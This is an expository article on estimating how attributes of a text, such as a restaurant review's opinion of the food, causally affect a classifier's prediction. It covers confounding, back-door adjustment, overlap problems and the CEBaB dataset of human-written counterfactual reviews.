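# Estimating the causal effect of a text attribute on a classifier's prediction without true counterfactuals

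## What is being estimated, and why the counterfactual text is missing

A text classifier takes a document and predicts something about it, such as whether an email is spam, which disease fits a patient's description, or how many stars a diner would give a restaurant. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and inspecting those parameters does not show why a document received its prediction.

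A star-rating classifier might give 3.8 stars out of five to the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The direct way to measure how much of that score comes from the praise for the food would be to run the classifier on the review the same diner would have written about the same evening if the lobster had been bad, then subtract that score from 3.8. But the diner never wrote that review, so researchers use substitutes: a similar review by another diner, a rewrite by a person or a language model, a simpler model that imitates the classifier, or a change to the classifier's numerical encoding of the text. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its collection of human rewrites with the lobster review, in an example in which the original has a human rating of four stars and a version with terrible lobster has two.

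An auditor may want such an estimate to learn whether a hiring classifier scores applicants differently because of their gender. A developer choosing among several models can rank them by how susceptible they are to that kind of bias (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, 2023). The same paper describes a doctor who receives a list of likely diseases from a classifier and could ask the patient more about the symptom that most affected the prediction.

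The approach began with images. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) considers photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. A classifier may detect bicycles without using the cars, so that editing the cars out barely changes its output, yet explanation methods that rely on correlation can still give "car" as the reason for the answer "bicycle". The paper proposes defining the car's influence by the effect of editing it out. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to text, where the edit is harder. Its example is a news commentary on a speech by Donald Trump. Deleting the adjectives is easy, but deleting Trump's name does not remove his influence, because the choice of politician also shaped the topics, the adjectives and the other people in the article, and a program could probably still work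 out whom the article is about.

### Individual and average effects

An attribute, which many papers call a "concept", is a property of a text that people can name and label. In a restaurant review, for example, the reviewer's opinion of the food can be positive, negative, or unknown if the review does not mention the food. The classifier, written *f*, is the model whose predictions we want to explain. A neural classifier converts the text into a representation, a long vector of numbers, and computes its prediction from that vector.

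The counterfactual text is the text that would have been written had one attribute been different and the rest of the situation the same. The individual effect of the attribute, which the literature abbreviates as ICaCE (individual causal concept effect), is the change in the classifier's output from the actual text to the counterfactual one:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x,\, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C = c'),\ U = u\big] - f(x)$$

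The effect is the classifier's average output over the texts *X* that could result from the situation *u* behind the review *x* if the food verdict *C* were set to its new value *c′*, minus the classifier's output on *x*. The notation *do* comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and marks a change imposed from outside.

The average effect, or CaCE, drops the reference to one situation:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C = c')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C = c)\big]$$

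The mean of the individual effects over the population equals the classifier's average output when the food verdict is set to *c′* in every situation, minus its average output when the verdict is instead set to *c*.

In an invented example, the lobster review could have become any of three equally likely texts had the food been bad, and the classifier gives those texts 2.1, 1.9 and 2.3 stars. Their mean score is 2.1 and the original scored 3.8, so the individual effect of turning the food verdict negative is −1.7 stars. If two other reviews in the population have individual effects of −0.9 and −0.4, the average effect over the three is −1.0, although the individual effects vary widely.

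A classifier usually returns a probability for each possible label, so the effect is a list of changes, one per label. Feder and colleagues reduce this list to one number by adding up the absolute changes. If the probabilities of three labels go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The total measures how far the prediction moved, but not in which direction.

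### The missing text

These definitions are the ones statisticians use for medical treatments, with the attribute in place of the drug and the prediction in place of the patient's health. In a drug trial, the missing item is an outcome, because a patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody observes how the same patient would have fared otherwise. A classifier can be run on any text, so here the missing item is the counterfactual text itself. Goyal and colleagues note that for images, the step from the image to the classifier's output is in principle known, since the researcher has the model, but the step from the world to the image may be very complex and is mostly unknown. The same holds for reviews. If we had the review that the diner would have written about the bad lobster, we could find the effect on the score with one run of the classifier and a subtraction.

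The diner could have written many such reviews, however. They might have written "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", or spent three sentences on the rubbery claws and mentioned the decor in passing, or made a joke of it. All of these keep the decor and the waiter the same, but the classifier may score them differently. The first term of the individual effect is therefore an expectation, an average over all the reviews that could have been written.

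The width of that range depends on what counts as "the same situation", and published definitions differ. Abraham and colleagues fix the state of affairs in which a person evaluates a restaurant, while Gat and colleagues condition on the text the person actually wrote. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) give the strictest definition in *LIBERTy*. They generate their texts with a language model, so they can fix everything. They give the model a list of attribute values, a persona for the author and a template for the text's structure, and they switch off random word choice so that the same input always produces the same text. To get a counterfactual, they change one value, keep the persona and template, and run the model again, which produces exactly one text. With random word choice left on, two runs that differed in one attribute value often produced entirely different stories with little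 wording in common, so a difference in score would reflect the story as well as the attribute.

Outside a simulation, nobody can regenerate a diner's review with one attribute changed and the noise held fixed. Toker and colleagues therefore treat even careful human rewrites as approximations of the unobserved effect. Averaging the scores of several approximate counterfactuals can lower the variance of the estimate, as Gat and colleagues argue, but it cannot correct an error that all the counterfactuals share.

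Every edit to an attribute also changes the wording, and a model may respond to either. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased a sentence, the answer changed in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. An auditor who saw only the 14.9% could easily mistake general sensitivity to wording for gender bias. Part of the problem is that a flip rate counts changes in every direction, so random sensitivity to wording accumulates in it. Much of that noise should cancel in an average of signed effects. Yang and colleagues still detected a clear directional effect of gender, even compared with paraphrases, on a task of guessing occupations from short biographies.

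In much of the literature on explaining models, "counterfactual" has a second meaning: a "counterfactual explanation" is an input similar to the original that receives a different prediction. For the lobster review, that could be the smallest edit that lowers the score to three stars, whichever attribute it changes. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, call such examples "contrastive" and use "counterfactual" only in the causal sense, for what would have followed from a specified change.

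### The classifier, the true rating and the reader

A review's verdict on the food can affect the classifier's score and people's star ratings by different amounts. Abraham and colleagues measured both effects. When the food verdict went from negative to positive, human ratings rose by 1.84 stars on average, and the output of a classifier built on the language model BERT rose by 1.90. For service, human ratings rose by 0.98 stars and the classifier's output by 1.42. The aim here is to explain the classifier, so an explanation method that returned 0.98 for service would be wrong, even though it matched the effect on people. Toker and colleagues also hold that an explanation should capture the effects of attributes as the model encodes them, including effects that rest on a spurious correlation.

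A text causes a classifier's prediction, but, as Bjøru and colleagues note, it rarely makes sense to say that the text causes the true attribute being predicted. In one of the simulated datasets in *LIBERTy*, a disease determines a patient's symptoms, and the symptoms determine what the patient writes. Changing what such a message says about a headache does not change the disease, but it does change the diagnosis that a classifier returns. Toker and colleagues found such changes in all five models they tested.

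Related research studies human readers instead of classifiers. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a platform that wants to know whether second-person pronouns make readers more likely to report a post as offensive, and Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study outcomes such as what readers come to believe. These studies face the same difficulty as a drug trial, because the researcher cannot query a reader at will or make the reader forget the first version. Readers may also misperceive what a writer intends. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the effect of the property a writer intends to convey from the effect of the property a reader perceives, and the two are equal only if, among other assumptions, readers perceive the intent correctly. Neubrander, Tierney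 and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, likewise separate the effect of the perceived property from the effect of assigning a document a label, since changing the label may also change other parts of the text. The two fields share methods, but an estimate of how readers respond is not evidence of how a classifier responds.

### Causal graphs, confounding and mediating attributes

"The rest of the situation the same" is still vague, so researchers make it exact with a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. In Abraham and colleagues' graph for restaurant reviews, arrows run from the state of the world (the restaurant, the evening and the diner) to the verdicts on food, service, ambiance and noise, from the verdicts to the text, and from the text through its representation to the prediction.

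The graph also defines the *do* notation precisely. Applying *do* to the food verdict means setting its value and erasing every arrow that leads into it, while leaving the other arrows in place. Selecting reviews with a negative food verdict is a different operation. A badly run restaurant tends to have both a poor kitchen and poor waiters, so reviews that complain about the food will often complain about the service too, and their lower scores reflect both complaints. Service is a confounding attribute here because it influences the prediction and is correlated with the food verdict without being caused by it. Simply comparing reviews with different food verdicts therefore attributes part of the service's effect to the food, by an amount that depends on how strongly the two verdicts are correlated. If there were no confounding attribute, this comparison would give the same answer as intervening.

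Other attributes may change because the food verdict changed. If a diner who has just eaten a bad lobster also becomes harsher about the decor, ambiance is a mediating attribute, one through which the food verdict acts on the text. There are then two legitimate effects to estimate. The direct effect is the effect of the food verdict with the mediating attributes fixed, and the total effect is the effect when they are free to respond. In the invented example, all three possible reviews kept the praise for the decor, and the direct effect was −1.7 stars. If one diner in four also turned against the decor, and the classifier gave those reviews 1.3 stars on average, the expected score would fall to 0.75 × 2.1 + 0.25 × 1.3 = 1.9, and the total effect would be −1.9 stars. Confounding attributes stay fixed in both calculations because a bad lobster does not change how the restaurant hires its waiters.

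Gat and colleagues consider a patient who reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, where a severe cough can itself cause a sore throat. To estimate the direct effect of the cough on a diagnosis, they asked the language model GPT-4 to rewrite the message with a weaker cough and everything else unchanged. To estimate the total effect, they asked it to weaken the cough while keeping only the loss of taste fixed, and pointed out that the cough could affect the throat. Of two rewrites made under the second instruction, one left the sore throat nearly as it was and the other made it milder. Both outcomes are possible for a real patient, but the total effect depends on how often each would happen, and a language model's rewrites may not produce them in those proportions.

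CaCE can refer to either the direct or the total effect. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a single attribute and leave all the others as they are, so their definition has no room for mediating attributes. They note that this assumption may fail when attributes exclude one another. In the restaurant graph of Abraham and colleagues, no verdict influences another, so the direct and total effects are the same. Toker and colleagues let each change spread through their graph before the language model writes the text, so they measure total effects.

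The difference between direct and total effects can decide the result of an audit. In the simulated job applications of *LIBERTy*, gender influences an applicant's quality label only through mediating attributes such as education and work experience. Its direct effect on the label is therefore zero, but its total effect is 0.369, compared with 0.913 for age. If a classifier learned these data perfectly, an auditor who changed the gender in an application and kept the mediating attributes fixed would find no effect. An auditor who asked what the application would have looked like if the same person had lived as the other gender would find a substantial one. Both results would be correct, because the first auditor measured the direct effect and the second measured the total effect.

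## How correlated attributes bias the estimate

An auditor often has nothing to work with except real texts, a label on each for the studied attribute, and the classifier's scores. The simplest estimate from these materials is the difference in means, which the literature abbreviates as CONEXP. It is the mean score of the texts that have the attribute minus the mean score of the texts that lack it. For a food verdict *F* that is either good (1) or bad (0),

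$$\mathrm{CONEXP}_f = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid F = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid F = 0]$$

The formula is the one for the average effect without the *do* operator, so the estimate also includes the effects of any other differences between the two groups of reviews.

### The size and sign of the bias

Suppose a classifier's score depends only on the verdicts on food and service, according to the rule 0.2 + 0.5*F* + 0.2*S*, where *S* is 1 for good service and 0 for bad. Half of 1,000 reviews praise the food. Service is good in 80% of the good-food reviews and in 20% of the bad-food ones, which gives four cells:

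| Food | Service | Reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 400 | 0.9 |
| good | bad | 100 | 0.7 |
| bad | good | 100 | 0.4 |
| bad | bad | 400 | 0.2 |

The good-food reviews average 0.86 and the bad-food reviews 0.24, so the difference in means is 0.62. But changing only the food verdict moves the score by 0.5, whatever the service was like. Service is good in 80% of the good-food reviews and 20% of the bad-food reviews, and the service coefficient is 0.2, so the difference in service adds the other 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12.

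The same split works for any classifier. Let *m*(*F*, *s*) be the mean score of the reviews with food verdict *F* and service verdict *s*. Each group's mean is a weighted average of its cells, and adding and subtracting the same sum gives

$$\mathrm{CONEXP}_f = \sum_s \big[m(1,s) - m(0,s)\big]P(s \mid F{=}1) \;+\; \sum_s m(0,s)\big[P(s \mid F{=}1) - P(s \mid F{=}0)\big]$$

The first sum compares reviews with the same service verdict and equals 0.5 here. The second sum is the bias, 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The bias is zero if good service is equally common in both groups or if service doesn't affect the score.

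The bias can also reverse the sign of the estimate. If the food coefficient is −0.1 and the service coefficient is 0.5, praise for the food slightly lowers the classifier's prediction. But the good-food reviews average 0.5 and the bad-food reviews 0.3, a difference in means of +0.2, because good food tends to come with good service.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, report a reversal of this kind in data on how companies respond to consumer complaints. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to receive a response within 15 days. After adjusting for the rest of the text, they estimated that politeness increased the likelihood by 20 points. The true effect is unknown, so the reversal shows how much the estimate can depend on adjustment but does not establish that 20 points is right.

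Crediting an effect to the wrong attribute can matter as much as getting its sign wrong. Feder and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier for news articles whose predictions correlate strongly with mentions of a politician. An auditor might conclude that the classifier is politically biased when it is actually responding to the adjectives journalists use about that politician.

### Back-door adjustment

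The usual remedy is to compare texts that match on the correlated attributes. In the causal graph, a back-door path is any route from the studied attribute to the prediction that begins with an arrow pointing into the attribute. If management quality affects both the kitchen and the waiters, one such path runs from the food verdict back to management quality, on to the service verdict, and through the text to the score. Holding the service verdict fixed blocks this path, even if nobody has measured management quality.

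The derivation takes three steps. Split the average score under an intervention by service verdict:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(F)] = \sum_s \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(F), S{=}s]\; P(S{=}s \mid do(F))$$

If the food does not influence the service verdict, intervening on the food leaves the frequency of good service alone, and the last factor becomes plain *P*(*S* = *s*). If, among reviews with the same service verdict, the food verdict is unrelated to anything else that affects the score, selecting good-food reviews gives the same average as making the food good, and the *do* in the first factor can go too. The result is the back-door formula:

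$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(F)] = \sum_s \mathbb{E}[f \mid F, S{=}s]\; P(S{=}s)$$

Service is good in 500 of the 1,000 reviews, so good and bad service each get a weight of one half. The average score with good food is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, and with bad food it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The difference is 0.5, which is the correct effect. For the classifier that penalises good food, the formula gives −0.1, which is also correct. One way to make this adjustment is to match each text with a real text that has the same labels on the other attributes.

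### Choosing what to hold fixed

The derivation assumed that the food does not influence the service verdict. Suppose instead that a bad meal makes diners judge the service more harshly, and that this alone produces the correlation. Changing the food from bad to good then raises the chance of a good service verdict from 20% to 80%. The score rises by 0.5 directly and by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 through the service verdict, so the total effect is 0.62. The estimate of 0.62, which was biased when the two verdicts shared a cause, is now correct. Adjusting for service would give 0.5, which is the direct effect but underestimates the total effect.

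The 1,000 reviews and their scores are identical in both stories, so an auditor cannot use a statistical test on them to decide which figure to report. The choice depends on the causal graph, which has to come from knowledge of restaurants and diners. If bad management and soured diners both contribute to the correlation, the total effect lies between 0.5 and 0.62, but the auditor cannot find the exact value from the reviews alone. An experiment that served a worse lobster to randomly chosen diners would let the auditor estimate it.

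Holding some variables fixed yields neither the direct nor the total effect. Gat and colleagues warn against adjusting for colliders, variables that the studied attribute and the outcome both influence. Selecting texts by a collider has the same effect as adjusting for it, so this mistake is easy to make by accident. Suppose food and service verdicts are unrelated, with all four combinations equally frequent, and the classifier is the original one. The difference in means over all reviews is then the correct 0.5. Now suppose the website hides every review that the classifier scores below 0.3, and the auditor collects only the visible ones. The reviews that criticise both food and service are gone, so the two verdicts are correlated in the auditor's sample. The good-food reviews still average 0.8, but the remaining bad-food reviews all praise the service and score 0.4, so the difference in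 means falls to 0.4.

Adjusting for more attributes is not always safer. Diners express a negative opinion of the food partly through negative adjectives, so an auditor who compared only reviews with equally many such adjectives would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

### Correlation in the training data and in the evaluation texts

Correlations between attributes have different consequences depending on where they occur. If developers train a classifier on reviews in which polite service and high ratings nearly always go together, it may learn to give service a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The true effect of service on this classifier is then 0.4, even if the correlation in the training data was accidental.

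A correlation in the evaluation texts, the ones on which the auditor computes the estimate, changes the estimate but not the classifier. The original classifier gives a difference in means of 0.5 for food if good service is equally common in good-food and bad-food reviews, 0.62 if 80% of good-food reviews and 20% of bad-food reviews have good service, and 0.68 if the proportions are 95% and 5%. Balancing the evaluation set would improve the estimate, for example from 0.62 to 0.5, but a hiring classifier that has learned to penalise women would still penalise them.

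Gat and colleagues planted a correlation in training data. They took tweets that people had labelled by stance on subjects such as abortion and climate change, and had GPT-4 rewrite 70% of them to sound as if a person of a certain age, gender or job had written them. They chose these profiles to correlate with the stance labels. A classifier trained on the original labels learned the correlation, and the writer's profile had a pronounced effect on its predictions. The effect was weak in a classifier trained on new labels from GPT-4, which labelled 64.8% of the tweets neutral, compared with 25.5% in the original labels. The two classifiers also used different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but we would expect the planted correlation to produce a difference in this direction. Feder and colleagues also induced correlations in training data to test their method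 of changing the representation.

### Combinations that do not occur

Back-door adjustment needs reviews in every cell of the table. Suppose good food always comes with good service and bad food with bad service. Then only two cells contain reviews, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Their difference, 0.7, is the sum of the food effect and the service effect, and a split of 0.5 and 0.2 fits the data as well as 0.7 and 0, or −0.1 and 0.8. More reviews of the same kind do not help. Regression software may still report a split, but that split comes from the software's settings. For example, ridge regression penalises large coefficients, so it would divide the 0.7 equally between the two verdicts.

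The overlap condition rules this out. It requires that, for every combination of the adjusted attributes that occurs, the probability that a text has the studied attribute lies strictly between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this probability the propensity score.

Estimates become unstable well before a cell is empty. Suppose 495 reviews praise both food and service, 495 criticise both, and five fall in each of the mixed cells. The adjusted estimate then depends mostly on the ten mixed reviews. If other features of the texts make scores within each cell vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the estimate is 0.032, four times as large as with the 400 and 100 reviews of the original table. Adjusting for more attributes also multiplies the number of cells. Ten yes-or-no attributes create 1,024 combinations, and each one that occurs needs some texts with the studied attribute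 and some without it.

Because a classifier will score any text, an auditor can also fill an empty cell by writing the missing reviews or having a language model write them. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) use a similar method in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* to estimate how anger in social media posts affects readers' judgments. They have a language model rephrase posts to sound angrier, then train another model to predict readers' responses, because no reader has responded to the new versions. An auditor can skip that second model by scoring the new texts directly with the classifier. Both methods assume that the language model changed only the intended attribute, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

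### Attributes nobody labelled

So far, every attribute that affects the score has had a label. A real classifier may also respond to unlabeled attributes, such as a review's length, tone or spelling. If satisfied diners write shorter reviews and the classifier gives shorter reviews higher scores, length biases the estimate for food in the same way as service did, but the auditor has no labels to adjust for it.

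In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer analyse the problem for experiments on readers. They call an attribute such as negativity in a campaign advertisement a latent treatment, because researchers can change it only by changing the text. Randomly assigning texts to readers ensures that the readers of negative and positive advertisements are alike, but the advertisements may still differ in subject, humour or subtlety. The difference in means therefore estimates the attribute's effect correctly only if the unmeasured attributes do not affect the outcome or are independent of the measured one. These are the same two cases in which the bias term for the restaurant reviews was zero.

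In *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology*, Schwitter, Bach and Klamm (2026) name two assumptions that experiments using texts as treatments rely on. Under "no aliasing", any unmeasured attribute that varies along with the studied one has no effect of its own. Under "no interaction", the effect of the studied attribute does not depend on the unmeasured ones. Fong and Grimmer examined 51 articles that used texts as treatments in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% had a design in which another attribute might have caused the effect, and 97% used a single text for each condition.

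Auditing a classifier with a single text can also give a misleading estimate. Suppose praise for the food adds 0.6 to the score when the service was good and 0.3 when it was bad. An auditor who edits one review that praises the waiter will find an effect of 0.6 and may report it as the general effect of praising the food. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts for each value of the attribute, so that researchers can measure other features afterwards and adjust for them.

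### Adjusting for the whole text

The text contains all the unlabelled attributes, but Gui and Veitch explain that adjusting directly for a language model's representation of the entire text fails. The text determines whether a review praises the food, so the propensity score given the full text is always 0 or 1, which leaves no overlap between reviews that praise the food and reviews that don't. Their solution keeps the information that bears on the outcome and discards whatever serves only to identify the attribute. They train a language model to predict two outcomes for each text, one with the attribute present and one with it absent, and adjust for this pair of predictions instead of the text. Texts with and without the attribute can share the same pair, which restores overlap if the discarded information was what identified the attribute.

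The method was tested on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, so the true effect was known. With strong confounding, noisy outcomes and a true effect of 1.0, its average error was 0.049, against 0.548 for a method that only modelled the outcome from the text. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 80% of the runs, and those of the simpler method in none. With little noise, weak confounding and no true effect, the simpler method did better, with an average error of 0.076 against 0.114.

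Neubrander and colleagues find that overlap can still collapse under this method, because the better a representation encodes the studied attribute, the fewer comparable texts can remain. They bound the share of comparable texts using *R*, the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve in guessing the attribute from the representation. Even the best predictor has at least a 10% chance of error on a text whose propensity score is between 0.1 and 0.9, so at most *R*/0.1 of the texts can have scores in that range. If *R* is 1%, that is at most 10% of the texts.

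Their remedy is to remove the words that define the attribute, such as "loved" and "hated" for sentiment, before building the representation. They tested this on documents simulated as random mixtures of topics, with a true effect of 0.5. The difference in means was off by 0.110. With the full representation, 99.98% of documents had propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, and an estimator that weights documents by these scores was off by 0.090. Removing the defining words reduced the share of documents with such extreme scores to 1.7% and the estimator's error to 0.009.

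Neubrander and colleagues tried using LEACE to erase all linear information about the attribute from the representation, but the bias returned to 0.110, the same as with no adjustment. After the erasure, the representation has the same average for texts with and without the attribute, so adjusting for it in a regression corrects nothing. Some information that predicts the attribute has to stay, because confounding attributes predict it too. The same problem may affect *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), in which Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues change an attribute by altering a language model's internal activations while it writes. They warn that the resulting texts "are not true counterfactuals", because correlated features change as well, and they remove information about the attribute from the representations before adjusting for them. In their simulations,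 this works better than adjusting for the full representations, but it may discard useful information when the unwanted changes are correlated with the attribute.

Deleting words is possible only if a known list of words defines the attribute. Even then, Neubrander and colleagues reduced the bias only from 0.235 to 0.100 on about 13,500 real Amazon reviews with a simulated binary outcome and strong confounding. Opinions about food are harder to delete because "terrible" can describe the lobster or the decor, and a diner can condemn a meal without using any word on the list.

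### Isolated effects and omitted attributes

Lin and colleagues assume that any representation will leave something out, and they estimate how much harm the omission could do. They distinguish an attribute's natural effect, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect, which compares texts with and without the attribute while the rest of the language follows the same distribution in both groups. For the restaurant reviews, the natural effect is the difference in means, 0.62. The isolated effect is 0.5, with both verdicts labelled and the 1,000 reviews as the population.

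The researcher must choose which distribution of the other attributes to average over, and the choice affects the answer when attributes interact. Suppose praise for the food adds 0.6 to the prediction when service is good and 0.3 when it is bad. The isolated effect is 0.45 over all 1,000 reviews, half of which report good service, but 0.54 over the good-food reviews alone, 80% of which do. Averaging over only the good-food reviews requires less overlap, since each good-food review needs a comparable bad-food review but not the reverse.

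For the bias from omitted attributes, Lin and colleagues adapt a bound from econometrics:

$$|\text{estimate} - \text{isolated effect}| \;\le\; \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the attribute and the adjusted features, and ν is the typical size of the weights. Each text's weight is 1 divided by the probability of its attribute value given the adjusted features, so rare combinations get large weights and ν grows as overlap worsens. *C<sub>Y</sub>* and *C<sub>D</sub>* express how much the omitted attributes would add to the prediction of the outcome and to the weights, respectively.

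In the restaurant example, we can calculate all four terms for an auditor who leaves out service. Service changes the score by 0.2 and splits 80 to 20 between good and bad or the reverse within each food group, so σ is 0.2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08. Half of the reviews praise the food, so every weight is 2 and ν is 2. Service explains all the remaining variation in the score, so *C<sub>Y</sub>* is 1. Including service would change the weights to 1.25 for 80% of the reviews and 5 for the other 20%, raising the mean squared weight from 4 to 6.25. *C<sub>D</sub>* is the square root of this proportional increase, √0.5625 = 0.75. The product is 0.08 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.12, which equals the bias of the difference in means.

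σ and ν can be estimated, but *C<sub>Y</sub>* and *C<sub>D</sub>* concern unmeasured attributes, so the researcher has to propose plausible values for them. Lin and colleagues also compute a robustness value, which is how much explanatory power the omitted attributes would need before the estimate could have the wrong sign. To give this value a scale, they drop features known to matter and measure how far the bound moves.

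Richer representations usually lower σ and raise ν. On Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes, Lin and colleagues adjusted for between two and nine categories of words. As they added categories, the estimates approached the true effect even though overlap worsened. A harder test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, whose effects had been compared in a clinical trial. MPNet, a language model whose representation is a long vector, had by far the worst overlap, and compressing its vector to 200 numbers brought the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. But for every representation they tried, the estimate's own confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero, so the test provides little evidence about which representation is best.

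### Ranking effects in the right order

Many uses of an explanation require only a ranking of effects, such as whether a hiring model responds more to gender or to experience. Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if, for any two attribute changes, its expected estimate is larger for the first exactly when the true average effect is larger for the first. The comparison is signed, so an effect of −0.5 ranks below one of +0.2.

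The difference in means can rank attributes in the wrong order. Suppose praise for the food adds 0.1 to the classifier's score, good service adds 0.5, and a quiet room adds 0.3. Suppose also that good service is 60 percentage points more common in reviews that praise the food than in those that don't, and that quietness is unrelated to both. The difference in means is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 for food and 0.3 for quietness, so food ranks first even though its true effect is a third as large.

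Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, meaning they rank effects correctly, for every causal graph from which the effect can be identified. They also prove that for any method that uses only the texts, the classifier's outputs and the labels of the studied attribute, one can construct a case in which the ranking is wrong.

The construction in the second part adds a hidden attribute that determines the studied one. Suppose, in a version where the hidden attribute appears in the text, that warm-tempered diners always praise the food in a warm tone and cold-tempered diners always criticise it in a cold tone. One classifier ignores tone, and its true effects are 0.5 for food and 0.2 for service. A second classifier is the same except that it adds 0.6 when the food verdict is bad and subtracts 0.6 when the tone is cold. These adjustments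 cancel in every existing review, so the classifiers agree on all the available data, and any method that uses only these data must give both the same explanation. But changing the food verdict from bad to good while keeping the tone the same changes the second classifier's score by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which ranks food below service. (The appendix prints the two adjustments with the opposite signs, which would raise the food effect; the proof holds with the signs given here.) The theorem shows that such failures are possible but not how often they occur in practice, and the constructed case involves a complete lack of overlap between the hidden attribute and the studied one.

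The appendix defines an approximate counterfactual as a text whose score equals the true counterfactual's score plus an error that averages zero. The first part of the theorem follows from this definition. Because the errors average zero, the expected estimate equals the true average effect, so the expected estimates rank the effects correctly. The theorem therefore assumes that approximate counterfactuals are unbiased and does not show that rewrites by people or language models are.

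Rewriting a text to change one attribute can easily change others too. A language model that has to turn praise for the food into criticism may also make the tone harsher or the review longer. If those changes lower the classifier's score, the errors do not average out across rewrites. Suppose two attribute changes have true effects of 0.30 and 0.25, and the rewrites have an average error of zero for the first and +0.10 for the second. The estimates are then 0.30 and 0.35, which reverses the ranking. The ranking stays correct if the average errors differ by less than the true effects do, as when every attribute change has the same error.

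Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over many possible datasets. The error can still be large in an estimate from one small sample or in the estimated effect for one review. The error also depends on the classifier's score, so the same rewrites can give an unbiased estimate for a classifier that ignores tone and a biased one for a classifier that does not.

If the assumption fails, the estimate for the classifier that responds to tone can be badly wrong. A language model that rewrites a cold, critical review as praise for the food may well make the tone warm too, since praise and warmth usually go together in the texts it was trained on. That classifier's score then rises by 0.5, the same wrong estimate as the difference in means, when the true effect is −0.1. Checking a set of rewrites for this problem requires counterfactual texts from another source to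 compare them with.

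## CEBaB: measuring effects with human-written counterfactuals

In early 2022, Abraham and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to write counterfactual versions of restaurant reviews, changing one opinion and keeping everything else the same. They named the dataset CEBaB, for Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark. The difference between a classifier's predictions on a review and on its rewrite is a measured effect, and researchers can check an explanation method's estimate against it.

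### Building the dataset

The workers started from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 American restaurants, which diners had written on the booking site OpenTable in 2010, and expanded them into 15,089 texts. An editor was asked to make a review's opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive or negative, or to remove it so that a reader could not tell what the diner thought. Five workers then labelled the aspect as positive, negative or "can't tell", and five workers rated the whole text from one to five stars. The majority label is the one that at least three of the five workers chose.

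An edit pair consists of two texts that come from the same original review and differ in their label for only one aspect. In the lobster example, the original (four stars) forms a pair with the version that calls the lobster terrible (two stars). That version also forms a pair with a third one that leaves the lobster out (three stars), so in some pairs both texts are edited versions. The number of pairs varies widely by aspect, with 1,316 for negative and unmentioned food but only 208 for negative and unmentioned noise.

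The majority label for the aspect matches the editor's goal in 99% of the edits, and 88% of the texts have a majority star rating. Workers accidentally labelled their own edits in 642 cases, but Abraham and colleagues found that removing those labels would have changed only 24 majorities.

The 99% figure covers only the aspect the editor meant to change. There is less evidence that the other aspects stayed fixed, because many texts lack labels for some of them. The sample record that Abraham and colleagues publish with the dataset has labels for service and noise but none for food or ambiance. Across the dataset, 9,541 of the 15,089 texts have noise labels. Nobody labelled tone, length or style, so the benchmark also has the problem of unlabelled attributes.

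### Splits and the exclusive training set

Abraham and colleagues divided the texts into training, development and test sets. They kept every original in the same set as all its edits, so that a classifier couldn't train on a review and then be tested on a lightly altered copy of it. If any text in one of these groups lacked a majority rating, they moved the whole group into the training set. Most raters therefore agreed on the star rating of each test review, so the scores are weak evidence of how well methods explain predictions for ambiguous reviews. The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face has 1,673 development texts and 1,689 test texts.

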